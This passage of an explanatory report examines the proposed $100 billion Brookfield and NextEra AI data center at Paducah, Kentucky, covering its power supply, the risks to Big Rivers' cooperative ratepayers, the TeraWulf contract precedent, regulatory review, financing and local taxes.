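Even that margin exists only when the whole plant is running. Gas plants shut down for maintenance and sometimes break down. If this one were available 90% of the time, it could average no more than 1.8 GW over a year, and the campus would use all of that at full load, leaving no surplus.

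The campus will probably use less than its maximum, though. If it averaged 80% of that maximum, or 1.44 GW, the same plant could send an average of 0.36 GW to the grid. The partners can reasonably expect some surplus, but its size depends on how much power the computers use and how well the plant runs.

The effect on prices would be small in any case. Peak demand in MISO, the regional market, is roughly 120 GW, and the 0.36 GW surplus is 0.3% of that. NextEra would own the plant, and the partners have not offered local customers a discount on the surplus, so a western Kentucky household would benefit mainly through slightly lower prices across the market.

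This arithmetic understates how useful the batteries are. MISO requires suppliers to have more capacity than they expect to need at the peak, and batteries can count toward that requirement. They can also supply power during a breakdown. The companies have not published how much energy the batteries would hold, but grid batteries often hold about four hours of output. If Paducah's 2.6 GW of batteries did the same, they would store 10.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

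The table shows how long 10.4 GWh would keep the campus running at full load, ignoring losses. The 0.5 GW from the grid is what DOE thought the site's existing connection might support.

| Situation | Shortfall | Time the batteries could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant out, no grid power | 1.8 GW | 5.8 hours |
| Gas plant out, 0.5 GW from the grid | 1.3 GW | 8 hours |
| Half the gas plant out, no grid power | 0.8 GW | 13 hours |
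| Half the gas plant out, 0.5 GW from the grid | 0.3 GW | About 35 hours |

With 0.2 GW to spare, the gas plant would need 52 hours to recharge the batteries while the campus ran at full load. The batteries could therefore cover a short failure, but not a week of repairs or a winter storm that interrupted the gas supply for days. In those cases the campus would have to buy a lot of power from the grid or shut down some of its computers. Shutting down computers would be far better for other customers, especially in a storm, when power is scarce and expensive.

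### The years before the gas plant

The first computers and the batteries could start up to four years before the gas plant, which is due in 2032 at the earliest.

The companies say that NextEra will add resources "in stages as the campus ramps up", so that new supply meets the data center's growing needs. But the gas plant is the only new generation they have named. Batteries cannot fill the gap because they only store electricity, and they slightly increase the generation needed, since they typically lose 10% to 15% of the electricity that goes through them.

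NextEra, a large builder of wind and solar farms, could supply the campus from new ones elsewhere in MISO until the gas plant opens. It could also bring in temporary gas turbines, though these tend to be less efficient and would need air permits. Alternatively, Brookfield could run very few computers before 2032. The partners have not announced any of these plans. Without one, the campus would run on power from existing plants in its first years, contrary to the promise of new supply.

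Big Rivers could not provide that power itself. A first phase of 500 MW at Paducah would equal 45% of Big Rivers' 1,114 MW of capacity, and its existing customers need much of that capacity. Big Rivers has also agreed to serve a 482 MW data center in Hancock County, which the developer TeraWulf wants to open by fall 2027.

That leaves the MISO market, where Big Rivers can buy power from plants across the central United States. Big Rivers could pass the whole cost on to Brookfield, so that nobody else paid for the campus's electricity. Other customers could still pay more for their own power, because extra demand can raise the market price for every buyer. Five hundred megawatts is only about 0.4% of MISO's peak, so the effect would be hard to notice in most hours, though it would matter more when supplies were tight.

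*Data centers need massive power* (Niemeyer, 2026) cites a Utility Dive report that attributed $6.3 billion of charges in PJM's capacity auctions to data centers. PJM is a neighboring grid that serves parts of Kentucky, and its capacity auctions pay power plants to be available when the grid needs them. The Paducah campus alone would have a far smaller effect, but it would be one of many new data centers drawing on MISO. Big Rivers' members have some protection that customers of other utilities lack, because Big Rivers owns power plants and earns more from them when market prices rise.

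The batteries could help a great deal in this period. If they held 10.4 GWh, they could run a 500 MW campus for almost 21 hours. Brookfield could charge them overnight and stop taking grid power during the busiest hours, when extra demand costs other customers most. The partners make a similar promise in their fact sheet, also published as Paducah American Energy Hub, which says the data center will use batteries "to avoid straining the electric grid" at times of peak local demand. A contract would need to specify the hours and amounts, because a battery owner can often make more money by responding to market prices than to local needs.

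### Who would pay whom

Brookfield would pay Jackson Purchase, the local cooperative, for retail electric service. Jackson Purchase would pay Big Rivers for wholesale power, and Big Rivers would presumably pay NextEra for the output of the gas plant and the batteries. The companies have described their roles but not the contracts between them, and NextEra might instead sell its power into the MISO market and settle the price with Brookfield separately.

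The two arrangements would put very different risks on the cooperatives. If Big Rivers signed a long contract to buy from NextEra, it might still owe NextEra money after Brookfield stopped paying. If NextEra dealt with Brookfield separately, NextEra would take most of that risk, which it can bear much better than a cooperative owned by its customers can.

At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a campus using 1.8 GW around the clock would owe about $79 million a month. If Brookfield missed one monthly payment and the cooperatives had no security for it, the loss would exceed $650 for each of the roughly 120,000 homes, farms and businesses on Big Rivers' network.

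Big Rivers has already lost customers this important. WEKU (2016) reported that two aluminum smelters, in Hawesville and Sebree, once accounted for about two-thirds of its load and revenue. They stopped buying its power in 2013 and 2014, leaving Big Rivers with power plants it no longer needed and fixed costs that its remaining customers would otherwise have had to cover. It later got permission to sell the spare power to as many as nine Kentucky cities. In a July order, the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) was still dealing with costs from the loss of the smelters' 850 MW.

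At Paducah, the equivalent danger is that the computers are removed before the gas plant has earned back its cost. Gas plants usually run for 30 years or more, but this one might be only five years old when Brookfield's first lease term ended. NextEra could sell the power elsewhere, but perhaps not at a price that covered its costs. Other customers would be protected from that loss only if Big Rivers had no obligation to keep buying the plant's power.

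### How a large customer's costs can reach other bills

Contracts can also fail to protect other customers when a utility miscalculates its rates. Big Rivers adjusts its rates through a fuel adjustment clause, which divides what it spends on fuel and purchased power by the electricity it sells. In August the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) reported that Big Rivers had included the cost of serving one industrial customer in that calculation but left out its sales to that customer. The charge for everyone else may therefore have been too high.

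If a utility spends $100 on fuel and sells 100 units of electricity, the fuel charge should be $1 a unit. If the utility leaves 20 units sold to a factory out of the calculation but keeps all the costs, it divides $100 by 80 and charges $1.25 a unit.

The customer was Nucor, a steelmaker. According to Big Rivers' *Regulatory Affairs & Compliance*, the PSC told the cooperative to count the sales to Nucor, but said it could seek to recover the reasonable costs of serving the company through a new charge. In June Big Rivers proposed a charge that would appear as a separate line on the monthly bills of its rural and large industrial customers, who would see the cost more easily but might still have to pay it.

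Big Rivers might not repeat this mistake at Paducah, because it says it handles market-based contracts differently. Block Mining, for example, pays directly for the power that Big Rivers buys for it in MISO, and those sales stay out of the fuel calculation. But the episode shows why the partners' reference to a "cost-of-service structure" is not enough. Customers need to know which costs Big Rivers would assign to Brookfield and which it would share among all its customers.

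Many of these customers' electricity bills have already risen. The average July bill at Kenergy, another of Big Rivers' three member cooperatives, was over $260 in 2026, up 39% in five years, according to WKMS. Those increases came before either data center had opened, so data centers on Big Rivers' system did not cause them, but they leave households less able to afford a new charge.

### The TeraWulf contract

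Big Rivers' agreement with TeraWulf is the closest precedent for a Paducah contract. It covers a data center on the site of the old Hawesville smelter, where the AI company Anthropic has signed a 20-year agreement to be the main user. As is planned at Paducah, Big Rivers sells wholesale power to a local cooperative, in this case Kenergy, which sells it to the data center.

Big Rivers explained the terms to the PSC in *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026). It will buy TeraWulf's power through MISO and pass the full market cost on to TeraWulf. The contract lasts 15 years, and for the first six TeraWulf must pay for at least 482 MW whether or not it uses the power, as the Pledge also requires.

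TeraWulf must also provide security worth twice its highest expected monthly bill. Because Big Rivers has to buy capacity a year ahead, TeraWulf must either prepay for it or guarantee the whole year's cost. If unpaid bills exceed the security, Big Rivers can bill daily and require payment by the next business day. Daily billing is a sensible protection during winter storms, when a week of market power can cost more than an ordinary month of it.

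Other customers could gain as well. TeraWulf will pay each cooperative a charge on top of the cost of its power, although Big Rivers has kept the amounts confidential. When Big Rivers' margins exceed a set level, it uses 60% of the excess to pay down old costs that it would otherwise collect through rates and returns the other 40% as credits on members' bills. Niemeyer (2026) reported in *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County* that the PSC expected the contract to bring in tens of millions of dollars.

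In a severe grid emergency, Big Rivers can cut TeraWulf's power before that of homes and other customers with firm service. WEKU (2026) reported that the utility would reduce the data center's use instead of resorting to rolling blackouts. A similar clause would be even more useful at Paducah, where the campus could use almost four times as much power as TeraWulf's data center.

The PSC approved the contract on 21 August. In a passage TeraWulf quoted in its press release, the commission found that the agreement "contains adequate protections for existing customers" and sets fair, just and reasonable rates. This is good evidence that Big Rivers can write a contract that both its regulator and a data center developer will accept.

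But the same terms would not protect other customers as well at Paducah. TeraWulf will use market power and an existing 482 MW connection, so if it leaves, Big Rivers can stop buying power for it. Brookfield's campus would need a new gas plant, which could easily cost $4 billion or more at recent prices. Security worth two monthly bills would be about $158 million at the price assumed above, or about 4% of $4 billion. If Big Rivers commits to buying the plant's output, it will need Brookfield to guarantee minimum payments for much longer than six years, or a guarantee from a parent company with enough money to honor it.

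### What the PSC can decide

The PSC has exclusive authority over the rates and service of the utilities it regulates, including Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase. It can suspend a proposed contract while investigating it, and reject the contract if the rates are not "fair, just and reasonable". Angie Hatton, who chairs the commission, told Hancock County residents in July that the commission had rejected contracts before.

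The TeraWulf case shows how a review of the Paducah contract might go. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026), Big Rivers filed the agreement on 14 April, and the commission suspended it in May for up to five months. Kentucky's attorney general joined the case and, like the commission's staff, sent Big Rivers questions. The commission held a public meeting near the site on 27 July but took no evidence there. Big Rivers and other parties then asked for a decision without a hearing, and the commission ruled a little over four months after the filing.

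More than a dozen residents spoke at that meeting, and none supported the project, WKMS reported. The PSC said it had reviewed their concerns, but it approved the contract. It mainly considered whether the rates and service were reasonable. As conditions of approval, the commission required the cooperatives to get its approval before any amendment takes effect, and TeraWulf to file its noise assessment and air modeling once they are complete.

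The commission could ask for similar conditions at Paducah, but it does not choose the site or negotiate DOE's lease. Federal regulators, not the PSC, oversee the MISO market and MISO's rules for dividing the cost of regional power lines. If NextEra sold its power into that market rather than to Big Rivers, the PSC might have little say over the price, though it could still refuse a retail contract that failed to protect local customers.

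Other state protections are weaker. Kentucky's House of Representatives passed a bill this year to write ratepayer protections into law, but it stalled in the Senate. Governor Andy Beshear's August order asks developers for an energy plan, and TeraWulf filed its plan within eight days, after PSC staff requested it. In it, the company gave assurances that it could meet its energy needs "without imposing additional costs on other utility ratepayers", but the contract determines who pays.

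As of early December 2026, no Paducah power agreement is known to have been filed with the PSC, and Big Rivers did not list one among its open tariff filings in August. There is still time, since TeraWulf's case took only a few months, but a Paducah case would probably take longer because the commission would have to examine a much larger load and possibly a long commitment to buy power from a plant that does not exist yet.

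### Power lines and who pays for them

The power infrastructure from the plant's years of enriching uranium is only partly available, although Paducah's mayor, George Bray, told Niemeyer that "all the infrastructure around that power is still available." The Department of Energy thought a data center might get about 500 MW from the old 3,000 MW system, which would leave the full campus about 1,300 MW short.

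A gas plant beside the campus could supply the rest over short lines. But the partners have not chosen a location for the plant, and if it connects through the wider grid, the lines between it and the campus will have to carry most of its output. The batteries could release up to 2.6 GW, five times what the existing connection might support, so the full set would also need new connections.

Byron Gary, an attorney at the environmental group Kentucky Resources Council, worries that other customers could end up paying for upgrades to the regional grid. He told Niemeyer that a developer may pay for the substation and lines that serve its own site. But if MISO does not assign the costs of larger regional upgrades to a particular data center, "they end up being socialized across all ratepayers". Gary said he imagined that Paducah would need significant upgrades of this kind.

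Regional figures give Gary some support. MISO's 2026 transmission plan includes more than $15 billion of projects, nearly $6 billion of which are driven by growth in demand, according to Energy Central. Claire Wayner of the energy research group RMI, quoted in the same article, wrote that existing customers pay for these projects even though the projects clearly result from large new users' requests. Neither Wayner nor Gary has estimated what Paducah would cost existing customers, and nobody can do so reliably until engineers have studied the connection.

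The companies respond that the data center will cover the cost of new infrastructure and that the investment will make the local grid more reliable. They do not mention regional lines in their fact sheet, so "new infrastructure" could mean everything the campus makes necessary or only the equipment that connects it. Ketchum's "not a dollar" claim is true only under the broader meaning.

A large customer also helps pay for existing transmission lines, which is a better argument for the companies than the one they make. TeraWulf will pay Big Rivers' standard transmission rate on 482 MW of capacity at Hawesville, which Big Rivers currently maintains with no smelter to pay for it.

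The same could happen at Paducah on a larger scale. Suppose Big Rivers' other customers use 1,000 MW at the peak, the campus uses 1,800 MW, and everyone shares the cost of the network in proportion. The campus would pay 64% of the cost of both the old lines and the new ones. Other customers would pay less than they do now as long as the new lines' annual cost was less than 1.8 times that of the old lines. If the campus closed, however, those customers would have to pay for all the lines themselves.

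Shared costs do not necessarily raise other customers' bills. The risk is that a utility makes expensive upgrades for a customer that then uses less power than it promised or leaves early. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring Brookfield to pay for upgrades in advance, or to keep paying for its share of the network until Big Rivers has recovered the cost. In April, the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin (2026) required changes to keep transmission costs from shifting from data centers to other customers.

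No contract at Paducah can protect other customers from every cost. Data centers have bid up the price of gas turbines, as Gary pointed out, and Kentucky utilities that need turbines for their own customers now have to pay more. NextEra's order for a 2 GW plant would add to the demand for turbines even if Brookfield paid the plant's full cost.

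## What the $100 billion figure means and who would pay it

Brookfield and NextEra have not published a budget for the $100 billion or said which costs it covers. Judging by the cost of similar campuses, it probably includes the first set of computer chips, which tenants often buy themselves. If so, Brookfield and NextEra might supply less than half of the money.

### How DOE and the companies describe the figure

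The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) and Brookfield differ on whether $100 billion is the minimum or maximum investment. On 29 July, DOE announced a "more than $100 billion privately funded investment". A week later, Sikander Rashid, who heads Brookfield's AI infrastructure business, told investors that the project should "attract up to $100 billion of private investment", according to Brookfield Asset Management's *Q2 2026 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript* (2026). Rashid's version is safer to use because Brookfield would have to find much of the money and DOE would not. His word "attract" also allows for the possibility that other companies would pay.

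In their joint release, the partners called the whole development a "$100 billion privately-funded project", which suggests that the total includes NextEra's gas plant and batteries. Reuters interpreted the figure the same way in a story that BNN Bloomberg carried as *NextEra, Brookfield plan US$100 billion data centre at U.S. uranium site* (2026).

The project website, Paducah American Energy Hub, adds that the $100 billion is "estimated over first 20 years of the project" and could change. Spread evenly over that period, it would be $5 billion a year, worth about $49 billion today at a discount rate of 8%. But the 20-year note may be boilerplate, because it also applies to the campus's 1.8 GW load and its 2032 completion date, and a completion date cannot be estimated "over" 20 years.

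### Whether Flatt meant a different $100 billion

In the July release from Brookfield and its partners, Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, called Paducah "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure". This describes Paducah as the start of a larger plan, so it does not support the claim that Brookfield will spend $100 billion there.

Brookfield already had a plan of that size. On 19 November 2025, it launched a $100 billion global AI infrastructure program with the chipmaker Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority, according to Brookfield Asset Management's *Brookfield Partners with NVIDIA on $100B AI Infrastructure Program* (2025). The program covers energy, land, data centers and computing. The launch announcement, Brookfield Asset Management's *$100 Billion Investment Program to be Deployed*, even has a section headed "Seed Investments". Flatt almost certainly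 had this program in mind, though nobody at Brookfield is known to have confirmed it.

The company has since made the two hard to tell apart. Brookfield Asset Management's August results, *Fundraised a Record $77 Billion in the Second Quarter* (2026), list "a $100 billion plan to develop an AI data center campus" at Paducah. Rashid gave both figures on the same call, up to $100 billion for Paducah and roughly $100 billion for the global program. If Brookfield paid for all of Paducah through the program, it would have nothing left for its projects in other countries. More likely, the two totals overlap, with Brookfield's share of Paducah counting toward the program and other companies paying for the rest of the campus.

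### What $100 billion would buy

The estimate works out to about $56 billion per gigawatt the campus could draw. That is high for the buildings alone but normal for an AI data center with its chips installed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia's products make up about $35 billion.

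Other large projects announced in 2025 fall into two groups, depending on whether the total includes chips.

| Project | Cost | Power | Cost per GW | Chips included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah | $100 billion | 1.8 GW | $56 billion | Not stated |
| Stargate, OpenAI's US building program | $500 billion | 10 GW | $50 billion | Apparently |
| OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, with chips | About $55 billion | 1.2 GW | $46 billion | Yes |
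| The Abilene campus without chips | $15 billion | 1.2 GW | $12.5 billion | No |
| Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana | $27 billion | About 2 GW | About $13.5 billion | No |

These comparisons are rough because some developers count all the power a campus draws and others count only its computing capacity. Paducah would cost $83 billion per gigawatt based on its 1.2 GW of computing capacity. Rashid told investors the site would support more than 2 GW of computing, which cannot be right for a campus that draws at most 1.8 GW. Rashid may have confused computing capacity with the gas plant's output or included a later expansion.

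The Abilene figures allow a rough estimate for Paducah. At $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment for a 1.8 GW campus would cost $22.5 billion. A gas plant might add $4 billion or more. Batteries holding four hours of output would add about $2 billion, assuming $200 per kilowatt-hour. The total is about $29 billion, less than a third of the announced $100 billion.

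Chips could account for most of the rest. At Huang's $35 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $42 billion for 1.2 GW or $63 billion for 1.8 GW, depending on which measure of power he meant. The whole project would then cost between $71 billion and $92 billion. Rashid described shortages of memory, processors and power, so prices may well be higher by the time anyone orders the equipment. That makes $100 billion a reasonable estimate for a finished campus with its first chips.

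The $100 billion figure is too low, however, to cover 20 years of computing. AI chips lose most of their value within about six years, so keeping the campus up to date would require at least two more sets of chips. At the same prices, the total would be well over $150 billion. If the $100 billion covers only the original construction and equipment, the partners would spend most of it by 2032, at roughly $20 billion a year.

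### Where Brookfield's share would come from

Brookfield Asset Management could not pay for even the buildings with its own money. Its total assets were about $20 billion at the end of June. Most of the money it manages belongs to clients such as pension plans, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, which pay Brookfield fees to invest it.

Brookfield finances AI projects from three sources. The first is the Brookfield Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Fund, the center of its global program, for which Brookfield aims to raise $10 billion from investors. Some of those investors, and others, can also invest directly in a particular project, which is called co-investment. The rest is debt that each project takes on and repays from its own income. If a project fails, its lenders can normally claim that project's assets but not Brookfield's other assets.

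If debt covered 70% of the $22.5 billion estimated above, investors would have to supply the other $6.75 billion. That is more than the $5 billion in commitments the AI fund had raised by August. Brookfield had reported the same amount at the fund's launch nine months earlier, so the fund had either grown very little or spent the time turning early pledges into formal commitments.

Connor Teskey, chief executive of Brookfield Asset Management, told investors that the firm invests in AI projects through its infrastructure, energy, real estate and credit funds as well as its AI fund. At the end of June, Brookfield had yet to call on $149 billion that clients had promised to those and other funds. Much of that money is meant for other investments, but Brookfield could plausibly raise the money for its share of Paducah if it had a contract to show lenders.

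Buying the chips would take even more money. A cloud company or AI developer might install its own, as tenants usually do. Brookfield also wants to buy chips and rent out the computing. Rashid expects power and computing together to take 60% of AI infrastructure spending over the next ten years. If Brookfield rented out computing at Paducah, it could collect more rent, but it would own equipment that loses value much faster than a building.

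### The missing tenant

As of early December 2026, Brookfield is not known to have named a tenant for Paducah. It could be negotiating with one privately, since data center customers often want their plans kept quiet.

The lack of a tenant matters because of Brookfield's investment rules. When an analyst asked what would protect the firm if the industry built too many data centers, Teskey replied, "We don't build on spec." He said Brookfield builds only after it has secured long-term revenue, and expects the first contract to return its investors' money with a profit. It therefore doesn't rely on finding a second tenant later.

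Rashid said Brookfield was well placed to sign "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Such a contract would let Brookfield borrow against the tenant's promised payments. It would also have to fit the federal lease, because a lender will not want to rely on a 15-year contract if Brookfield might lose the land after ten years.

If Brookfield keeps to its rule, construction at Paducah depends on an AI company as much as on DOE. The campus is due to open in 2028, and DOE has allowed one to two years for construction, so Brookfield would need to sign its first tenant by the end of 2027 at the latest. It could sign a tenant for part of the campus first and build the rest in stages. Spending the full $100 billion would then depend on several later decisions.

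This is a sensible way to limit losses, and it also means Brookfield has risked little so far. Rashid contrasted Paducah with private sites that require "a speculative capital outlay". A developer that has not bought the land can withdraw at little cost if no tenant appears.

A contract cannot remove all the risk, because a tenant that runs out of money can stop paying, and the AI companies that need the most computing do not always have the strongest finances. Rashid accepted that worries about overbuilding were "reasonable" and compared AI with the railroad boom of the 1800s and the fiber-optic boom of the early 2000s, when some investors lost heavily.

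### The autumn results and the fall in AI shares

Brookfield Asset Management raised $25 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which *Brookfield Asset Management Raises $25B in Q3* (Echikson, 2026) attributes to infrastructure investment. Clients committed about $50 billion to infrastructure over the past year, including $10 billion for AI infrastructure and infrastructure debt combined, according to *Brookfield Asset Management Q3 FRE $864M (+15%), DE $763M (+15%)* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a machine-written summary of the company's filing. The summary does not give the AI fund's share. The parent company, Brookfield Corporation, had $207 billion available to invest across the group.

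Neither Brookfield nor NextEra is known to have announced a tenant, a budget or a financing deal for the Paducah campus with its third-quarter results. NextEra reported three hub agreements in October, but it is unclear whether any of them is for Paducah.

The results also cover too early a period to show the effect of the fall in AI shares. The $25 billion came in between July and September, before the worst of the selling. Brookfield published the results on 6 November, the day after the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, dropped 5.5%. Reuters attributed the drop partly to worries about how companies would finance AI spending and whether it would pay off. Teskey's assurance that credit markets could "absolutely" support the AI buildout dates from August.

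Lower share prices could hurt Paducah, even though they do not change the cost of a data center or cancel a signed contract. The harm could be greater than at a campus already under construction, because Brookfield has yet to find a tenant and its lenders have yet to commit. A large cloud company can pay rent from its existing profits, but a younger AI company often needs new investors first. If those investors become cautious, lenders may ask the AI company for more security or charge Brookfield more for the loan. A delay is more likely than a cancellation, and Brookfield could also build a smaller first phase.

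### Jobs for the money

The partners expect 600 permanent jobs, which is about $167 million of investment for each. Without the chips, it would be about $48 million.

Kentucky's previous record investment, by contrast, came to about $1.2 million per job. In 2021 Ford and the Korean battery maker SK announced that they would spend $5.8 billion on battery factories at Glendale and create 5,000 jobs. Kentucky did not get all it was promised there either. Demand for electric vehicles was weaker than expected, and in December 2025 Ford said it would lay off about 1,600 workers while it converted the site to make batteries for energy storage.

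The high cost per job shows that the $100 billion is a poor guide to what the local economy would gain, though it is not in itself a loss to Paducah because private investors would be paying. Most of the money for chips would go to manufacturers outside Kentucky. Local businesses would earn more from the roughly 8,000 construction workers, who need housing and meals, but only while the building work lasts. If the permanent jobs paid an average of $80,000, an assumed figure, their total payroll would be $48 million a year, and a 1% local payroll tax would raise $480,000.

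### Which taxes would apply

Property tax could bring in far more. Federal land is exempt, but states can tax a private company's interest in it. In *United States v. City of Detroit* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld a Michigan tax on a business that leased a federally owned factory. Kentucky generally taxes for-profit companies that lease exempt property, with some exceptions, including one for federal property on which someone already makes equivalent payments in place of taxes. The case for taxing Brookfield's buildings is stronger still, because Brookfield would own them under the terms DOE offered.

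Greater Paducah Economic Development compared the $100 billion with McCracken County's existing $7 billion of property. Because the chips would lose value quickly, a fairer comparison would use only the estimated $29 billion of buildings and power equipment, which would still be about four times the existing tax base. At an assumed local rate of 0.7%, that $29 billion would yield about $200 million a year in taxes if all of it were in the county and fully taxable.

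The project might not be fully taxable. Kentucky cities and counties can use industrial revenue bonds to reduce a company's property tax. The local government issues the bonds, takes title to the project, and leases it back to the company. The project is then exempt from local property tax because the government owns it, though the company usually agrees to make smaller payments instead. No such deal is known for Paducah, but one could remove much of the revenue local officials have been talking about.

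Kentucky also exempts equipment at data center projects it approves from its 6% sales tax. Lawmakers created the exemption in 2024 for large projects in Louisville's county and extended it to the rest of the state in 2025. On $42 billion to $63 billion of chips, it would be worth $2.5 billion to $3.8 billion, or at least $4 million for each permanent job. The savings would recur whenever a tenant replaced its chips.

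The state would lose that money only if the campus would have come without the exemption. Many other states offer one, so a developer comparing sites could reasonably expect it. But Paducah has advantages other states cannot easily copy, including a large federal parcel and the old plant's water system. Bruce Wilcox, who heads Greater Paducah Economic Development, said state and local leaders had spent years "aligning tax policy" for an opportunity like this one. Neither the state nor the partners are known to have announced whether the campus has applied for the exemption.

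Taxes on the campus's electricity could be a steadier source of revenue. Local officials expect the state sales tax to apply to the campus's power, but that money would go to the state because Kentucky has no local sales tax. School districts can separately tax utility bills at up to 3%. If the campus ran at full load and paid $60 per megawatt-hour, its electricity bill would be about $946 million a year, and a 3% tax would raise about $28 million for schools.

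Schools would not keep all of their gains, because Kentucky gives less state aid to districts with more taxable property. Craig Clymer, the county's judge-executive, hopes to use the new revenue to keep cutting taxes, but any tax on the chips would bring in less each year as they aged. If the county cut other taxes based on the first payments, it might have to raise them again within a few years.
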